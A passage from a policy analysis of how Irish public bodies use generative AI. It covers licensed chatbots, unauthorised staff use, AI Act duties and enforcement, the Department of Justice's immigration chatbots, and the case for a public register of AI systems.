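The Australian government's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It recommends enabling staff to use public tools and argues that restrictive policies lead to use that agencies can't see. If this is right, the Irish advice could weaken the oversight it is meant to protect.

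### What a contract changes

A contract mainly changes what the supplier may do with data. Microsoft's Copilot Chat is the Department of Enterprise's preferred chatbot. The department told eolas Magazine that it chose the product because its data protection keeps departmental data private and prevents it from being used to train foundation models. Staff may use another application if a risk assessment confirms similar protection.

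Licensing a generative AI tool does not by itself give an organisation oversight of how staff use it. The department said that it does not record exactly what individual staff use generative AI for. It may well hold technical logs, but these provide oversight only if someone reads them. The department in the NCSC's example records prompts, outputs and uploaded files, and its security team reviews the log every month.

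Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties doubts how much licensed tools add. In the Dublin Inquirer's *While council staff are barred from using free AI chatbots*, he accepts that a licence holder, unlike a user of the free version, can in principle hold the company to account. Suppliers claim that the licensed version is different, but "we can't verify, of course", he says.

The checks in the NCSC's example partly address this concern. The department reviews the supplier's security certificates and reports, and confirms each month that an update has not reset the opt-out from model training. These checks can show that the supplier has sound security practices and that the opt-out is on, but Shrishak is right that they can't directly show that the supplier honours it. Customers of most cloud services face the same problem, though. If a department already trusts a company with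 its email, trusting it with prompts adds a fairly modest risk, and the company could lose a lot of government business if it broke its word.

A chatbot licensed under contract can still invent facts, and an official who trusts it because the employer paid for it may check its answers less carefully. Shrishak called these systems "probabilistic generators" and said that accuracy was "more out of a fluke than a design". That goes too far, since developers train models to be accurate, and Revenue's query routing did not improve by luck.

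The Department of Enterprise deals with this by making staff "100 per cent responsible" for what they produce. Anyone who used generative AI for a document must say so when they send it for approval, and must also say that they checked the sources. Several officials review some documents before publication.

Checking that a source exists isn't always enough. Cat O'Driscoll, a Dublin city councillor, gave the Dublin Inquirer the example of asking a chatbot for four paragraphs on the city's air quality. The chatbot might draw on official data that, in her view, always makes the air look good. The paragraphs could mislead even though the citation was real, so the official needs to know the subject.

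### Unauthorised use and AI in existing software

Sanchez-Graells welcomed the Irish default as responsible because it forces a body that wants generative AI to assess it first and look for a tool with suitable safeguards. He also thought the default would be hard to enforce. He described two ways round it: staff can use free services without permission, which he calls shadow AI, and suppliers can add AI to software that a body already has, which he calls AI creep.

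The best figures on unauthorised use come from Britain. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) describes a survey of 1,265 civil servants, 30% of whom said they used AI at work. Of those, 59% at least sometimes used tools that their department had not given them, which is about 220 people, or 18% of everyone surveyed. The figures don't show whether these people broke a rule or whether their department had given them any other AI tools to use. Irish officials may behave differently, but the Irish figure is unlikely to be close to zero.

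The NCSC seems to accept this. In its example, a department adopts an approved assistant partly to reduce shadow AI, then checks its systems every month for unapproved tools to see whether staff have switched. This is more promising than a ban alone, because an official with a long report and a deadline has an approved tool to use.

The access rule is harder to apply to AI creep because it assumes that one person requests a tool and another approves it, and nobody makes such a request when a word processor is updated. In 2023 the Department of Children told eolas Magazine that it was moving to Microsoft 365, which included services labelled as AI, and that suppliers were increasingly building AI into standard products (*Government departments' AI approaches*). By May 2025 a few staff at the Department of Social Protection were trying an office software upgrade that included some AI tools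 "as standard".

A public body can deal with some of this through its contracts, by requiring notice of new AI features and keeping them off until it has assessed them. The NCSC's example includes tests after significant updates, but only for an assistant that the department already knows is AI.

### What departments and councils have done

The broadest evidence on practice dates from just before the Guidelines. *Government departments and agencies take mixed approach to AI, survey finds* (The Irish Times, May 2025) reports the replies that Malcolm Byrne, a Fianna Fáil TD, obtained from 18 departments and 40 other public bodies at the end of January 2025. About a third of the departments and 60% of the other bodies had their own AI policy or planned one. Half of the departments, and slightly more of the other bodies, had provided or planned training.

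These numbers are low, given that 19 months earlier the NCSC had made any use of generative AI conditional on a usage policy and staff awareness. Around 12 departments had no policy of their own and no plan for one. Many pointed to the general guidance instead. That guidance is adequate for a department that uses no generative AI, but it doesn't specify which tools staff may use or for what.

The individual replies varied widely. The Agri-Food Regulator did not permit generative AI, and the National Transport Authority prohibited it "by default" while recognising its potential benefits. Teagasc, the agriculture and food development authority, was already using large language models and acknowledged their risks. Fourteen departments ruled out AI in designing or formulating legislation.

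Byrne saw "an abundance of caution" in the replies and hoped the Guidelines would change that. James Geoghegan, a Fine Gael TD, was also underwhelmed by departments' use of AI, according to the Irish Examiner's *Government criticised for not doing more to roll out AI*. Their impatience is understandable, but a department that had not yet trained its staff or written a policy was right to hold back, given the NCSC's advice.

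By early 2026 some councils had banned free generative AI tools and offered staff a paid alternative. Dublin City Council barred staff from using free tools for any work task and bought licences for Copilot, the Dublin Inquirer reported. South Dublin County Council also prohibited free tools and had a limited number of Copilot licences. Dún Laoghaire-Rathdown had no council-wide licence but was testing Copilot for 90 days alongside eight other local authorities. Its policy covered which tools staff could use and prohibited them from entering confidential information into public ones.

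Dublin City Council's ban applies to staff but not to elected councillors. In February 2026 the council sent councillors an hour-long training session on using the free version of ChatGPT to write press releases and speaking points. O'Driscoll, who had requested a seminar on Copilot, thought the council had probably sent the wrong one. The trainers advised councillors not to enter personal data, confidential information or anything about internal council decisions, but this advice was not a binding rule.

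## What the law requires and who checks

No regulator can fine a public body for ignoring the Department's advice on chatbots or for not filling in its Canvas. The AI Act, however, is binding and applies to both the public and private sectors, as the Department of Enterprise (2026) noted when it announced Ireland's implementing Bill. The Bill created no new duties for organisations that build or use AI. According to Lynch and Davis (2026), in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, those duties were already part of Irish law, but Ireland still had to decide who would enforce them.

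### The classes and their dates

The Department sorts uses of AI into the AI Act's classes, which Sheehan lists as unacceptable, high, limited and no risk. A system's class depends mainly on its purpose, so the same language model can be in one class when it summarises a report and in another when it ranks job applicants.

Unacceptable uses have been illegal since February 2025. They include social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the EU's 2026 amendments add AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent. A public body is more likely to break the ban by accident than on purpose, for example by buying call-centre software with a feature that infers how staff are feeling from their voices.

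Some high-risk systems are part of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, which could include software for reading heart scans. Others are stand-alone systems for purposes the Act lists, in areas such as education, employment, public benefits, policing and migration. The list includes systems that evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits, so the screening system in the grant example would be high risk if the grant is such a benefit. Clerks' review of every refusal is a safeguard, but it would not normally move the system to a lower risk class.

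The main duty for limited-risk systems is to be open about the use of AI. People must know that they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. A body that publishes AI-generated text on a matter of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it, unless someone has reviewed the text and taken editorial responsibility for it. This exception probably covers most departmental press releases. The Act sets no specific duties for systems with little or no risk, such as spam filters.

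These transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although suppliers of generative AI already on the market had until 2 December to start marking its output. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were also due to start in August 2026, but the EU's simplification amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them to 2 December 2027 and the rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028. According to Lynch and Davis, the European Parliament approved the new dates on 16 June 2026, leaving only formal adoption by the Council.

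A public body that installs a high-risk system before the rules start may have even longer to comply, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems compliant. So for at least the next year, a body with a high-risk system has more to do under the voluntary Guidelines than under the binding Act.

### Using a high-risk system

Once the rules apply, a public body that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign trained people with real authority to oversee it. The body must make sure the data it feeds in is relevant, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if it seems dangerous. Before using such a system in the workplace, the body must tell staff and their representatives.

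Before first use, the body must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. This describes how and how often the body will use the system, which groups it could affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. A well-completed Canvas would supply much of this. The body keeps the Canvas internally, but it must notify a regulator of the assessment's results.

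The body must then register its use of the system in an EU database, and it can't use a system that the provider was required to register but didn't.

Finally, it must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. In the grant scheme, a sentence in the refusal letter would be enough. An applicant seriously harmed by the refusal could then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so the office would need to keep that information.

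### Suppliers, users and personal data

The 2024 *Interim Guidelines for Use of AI in the Public Service* place responsibility on the user. This is right from the point of view of a grant applicant, who deals with the grant office and has never heard of its supplier. But it describes the AI Act poorly. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, document it and put it through a conformity assessment. A county council could do very little of this for a system it had bought. Managers who believed the 2024 wording might try to do the supplier's job, or fail to insist that the supplier do it.

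The Department's guidance has since moved closer to the law. According to Werner, the 2025 text covers cases in which a public body is both provider and deployer. A public body can easily become a provider by accident. If its staff start using a general-purpose chatbot to assess asylum claims, they have given it a high-risk purpose, and the body takes on the provider's duties.

The 2024 wording is also wrong that bodies need permission to use personal data, and this error could do more damage than the other. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if people give it freely, and someone who needs a grant can't easily refuse the office that pays it. A team that followed the 2024 wording could get signed consent from thousands of people and still have no lawful basis for its system. The Data Protection Impact Assessment is a good time to find the legislation that allows the body to use the data.

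In June 2025 the Data Protection Commission fined the Department of Social Protection €550,000 over facial matching for the Public Services Card. The Commission found that the department had not identified a valid legal basis for collecting people's biometric data.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself count as such a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. The restriction could therefore apply to a public office whose staff approve automated refusals with little review. It is already in force, unlike the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

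### The immigration chatbots

In the working group's terms, a chatbot for asylum seekers was both low risk, as a chatbot, and high risk, because of its context.

The Department of Justice had a chatbot called Erin, and another, Tara, for citizenship and other immigration questions. Until summer 2025, the International Protection Office, which handles asylum claims, sent an automatic email encouraging people with "urgent" questions to ask Erin, according to the Dublin Inquirer's *Was the Department of Justice using experimental chatbots to give immigration advice?* Some of Erin's answers were wrong or misleading. On 4 November 2025, the Minister for Justice, Jim O'Callaghan, told the Dáil that his department had retired Erin.

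O'Callaghan also said that neither Erin nor the original Tara used AI. Both gave scripted answers. The AI Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules people have written, so it would probably not have applied to Erin, however bad its advice was.

The new Tara uses AI from Microsoft Copilot. Officials tested it and marked nearly all of its answers correct. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) obtained the test records through freedom of information requests and gave them to Wendy Lyon, an immigration solicitor, who disagreed with some of the marks. Tara had answered that any adult who had legally lived in Ireland for five years could apply for citizenship, but years on a student permission don't count. It had also told someone who had recently become an EU citizen to apply for residence rights as a relative of an EU citizen. Lyon thought this person probably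 didn't need to apply for anything.

Two bad answers are too few to estimate an error rate, and they turned up in testing, where errors should be found. The marking is the bigger problem, because a test catches only the errors that the marker can recognise, and the department did not say whether a lawyer had reviewed the answers. Having an immigration lawyer mark a sample would have cost very little compared with the €229,454 that the department paid Ludex, a Dublin company, to support and maintain the two older chatbots.

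The records also show how the department handled one of the seven principles, "environmental and societal well-being". Officials wrote that the chatbot was in line with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals because it helps people find information. Shrishak had asked for an environmental assessment and a cost-benefit analysis, but the department had neither.

Criticism continued on 1 September 2026, when *Department of Justice criticised for using AI to manage immigration status* (McNally, 2026) reported the ICCL's view that shortcomings in the system "present a real risk of harm" to some of society's most vulnerable people. The department had already told the Dublin Inquirer that it used AI "in a low-risk way", that it had trained its staff, and that the chatbots made website information easier to find without giving detailed personal or legal advice.

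"Manage" could mean anything from telling applicants the status of their files to recommending who should stay, and the AI Act treats these two uses very differently. The department has described using AI to book appointments and answer queries about the status of applications, which is closer to the first.

| | A chatbot that answers questions | A system that helps officials decide asylum, visa or residence cases |
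|---|---|---|
| Class | Limited risk | High risk |
| What people must know | That they are dealing with a machine | That officials use the system in deciding their case |
| Trained staff to oversee it | Not required | Required |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Not required | Required before first use |
| Registration | Not required | Required, in a part of the EU database closed to the public |
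| Duties start | August 2026 | December 2027 |

(Citizenship is missing from the right-hand column because the Act's list of migration uses doesn't mention it.)

The department is probably right about Tara's legal class. It is probably also Tara's provider, since it put the Copilot-based chatbot into service under its own name. If so, the department, not Microsoft, must make sure people know they are talking to AI.

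Calling the chatbot low risk in the everyday sense is much harder to defend. If an asylum seeker misses a deadline because of a wrong answer, she may be as badly off as if an official had wrongly refused her. She may also be harder to help, because there is no decision to appeal and perhaps no record of the wrong answer. Telling her that she is talking to a machine doesn't help her identify which answers are wrong. The GDPR is also of limited use, since a general question about the rules may involve no personal data. For chatbots like this, a public body has to provide most of the protection itself, by testing them with specialists and passing difficult questions to staff.

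### Who can check

The government published the Bill to create an AI Office of Ireland on 19 June 2026, and it became law on 21 July as the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026). The minister announced the establishment of the Office on 30 July and expected it to be operational by 2 August, according to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026). The government appointed a chairwoman and board within days, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026). The Irish Act takes effect in stages, on dates that the Minister for Enterprise sets by order.

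The Office mainly coordinates. It helps regulators share information and find technical expertise, promotes innovation, and raises public awareness. Anyone can complain to it about a breach of the AI Act, but it will usually pass the complaint to one of 15 competent authorities, most of them existing regulators. Neither the Office nor these authorities enforce the Guidelines.

The Data Protection Commission is the authority for high-risk systems in policing, migration and the courts, including any that help to decide asylum claims. It also enforces the GDPR for every system that uses personal data, whatever its risk class. For most public bodies, it will be the most important regulator for some time.

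Some of the other choices are awkward. The HSE is one of the 15 authorities, but it also runs the public health service and has its own AI strategy. It isn't obvious how it would investigate a system in one of its own hospitals. The Minister for Enterprise is another, and his department encourages its staff to use generative AI. Both have relevant expertise, and the AI Act requires authorities to act impartially, but an outside body should probably handle any investigation into either of them.

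An authority that suspects a breach can refer it to an independent adjudicator. If the adjudicator finds a breach, the authority decides whether to adopt the finding, and a fine takes effect only when the High Court confirms it. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The maximum for a public body is €1 million, even for a prohibited practice.

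The €1 million cap on fines is a small sum for a large department, and the money goes to the Exchequer, which funds most public bodies. The cap is reasonable, because a bigger fine would mostly take money from the services that the injured people rely on. Publicity will probably deter officials more than a fine, since authorities may publish their findings. The authorities can also issue a prohibition notice, which takes a dangerous system out of use immediately, even if the public body appeals.

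The fines also have a gap, because the Irish Act ties them to lists of breaches in the AI Act, and the list for deployers, as adopted in 2024, leaves out the fundamental rights impact assessment. A public body that skipped the assessment would seem to risk an order to complete it, but no fine.

### Equality law and the human rights commission

IHREC, the human rights commission, is one of nine bodies with special powers to protect fundamental rights. It can request the documents that the AI Act requires for a high-risk system. If these aren't enough to establish whether someone's rights were breached, it can ask the responsible authority to organise a test of the system. These powers would have helped in a case like the Dutch child benefit scandal, which IHREC raised with the Oireachtas committee in October 2025. But they don't cover chatbots like Tara, and few of the documents are required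 before December 2027.

IHREC's complaint that the Guidelines leave out the Public Sector Equality and Human Rights Duty is therefore a substantive one. The duty, which dates from 2014, requires a public body to have regard, in all its work, to the need to eliminate discrimination, promote equality and protect the human rights of its staff and the people it serves. The body must also identify the relevant issues in its strategic plan and report on them every year. The duty applies whatever the software's risk class, and whether or not the software is AI, so it applied to Erin and applies to Tara.

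A project team works from the Guidelines and the Canvas, and may never open the 2014 legislation. Adding the duty to the Guidelines would take a paragraph and would prompt the team to think about asylum seekers before it launches a chatbot for them. The Department could fairly reply that the duty binds public bodies whether or not the Guidelines mention it, and that fairness is already one of the seven principles. The duty is also fairly weak, since public bodies must "have regard" to its aims but need not achieve them, and nobody can sue on the duty alone.

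### The case for a public register

The Irish Act requires the AI Office to keep a register of prohibited practices, serious incidents and other reportable events, along with high-risk systems in critical infrastructure. There is no general list of the systems that public bodies use. From December 2027 the EU database will cover some of these systems, but only high-risk ones, and the public won't be able to see the entries for policing and migration. Tara would not appear in the register or the EU database.

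The best argument for a mandatory public register is the trouble Shrishak had in finding out about the chatbots. The Department of Justice refused him some documents and said it had no tender or contract records because other bodies had funded the project. One of those bodies was Enterprise Ireland, a State agency that supports Irish companies, which said it had no such records either. It described the scheme as "pre-commercial" and said that buying a finished product would have needed a full tender. The supplier's name and fee became public when the minister gave them to the Dáil. Barry Lowry, the government's chief information officer, told the Oireachtas committee that he didn't know much about these chatbots, and an asylum seeker would have had even less chance of finding out about them. A register would also help officials, because a council that wants a chatbot could see who already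 has one and what went wrong with it.

However, a register takes work to compile and more work to keep accurate. Suppliers now add AI to ordinary office software, so a rule that covered every system could produce thousands of entries about spelling and search tools. Detailed entries on fraud detection might help fraudsters. An entry for Tara would not have corrected its answers. Public bodies may also not comply. Britain made a similar register mandatory for central departments in 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that it had only 33 records by January 2025.

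These are good reasons to keep a register narrow. It could cover only systems that deal directly with the public or affect individual cases, with a short entry for each giving its purpose, supplier, cost, test results and a contact. It could leave out sensitive details of fraud detection. A body that has followed the Guidelines should have nearly all of this on file, so the extra work would be small. A body that couldn't fill in the entry would learn that it lacks basic information about its own system.
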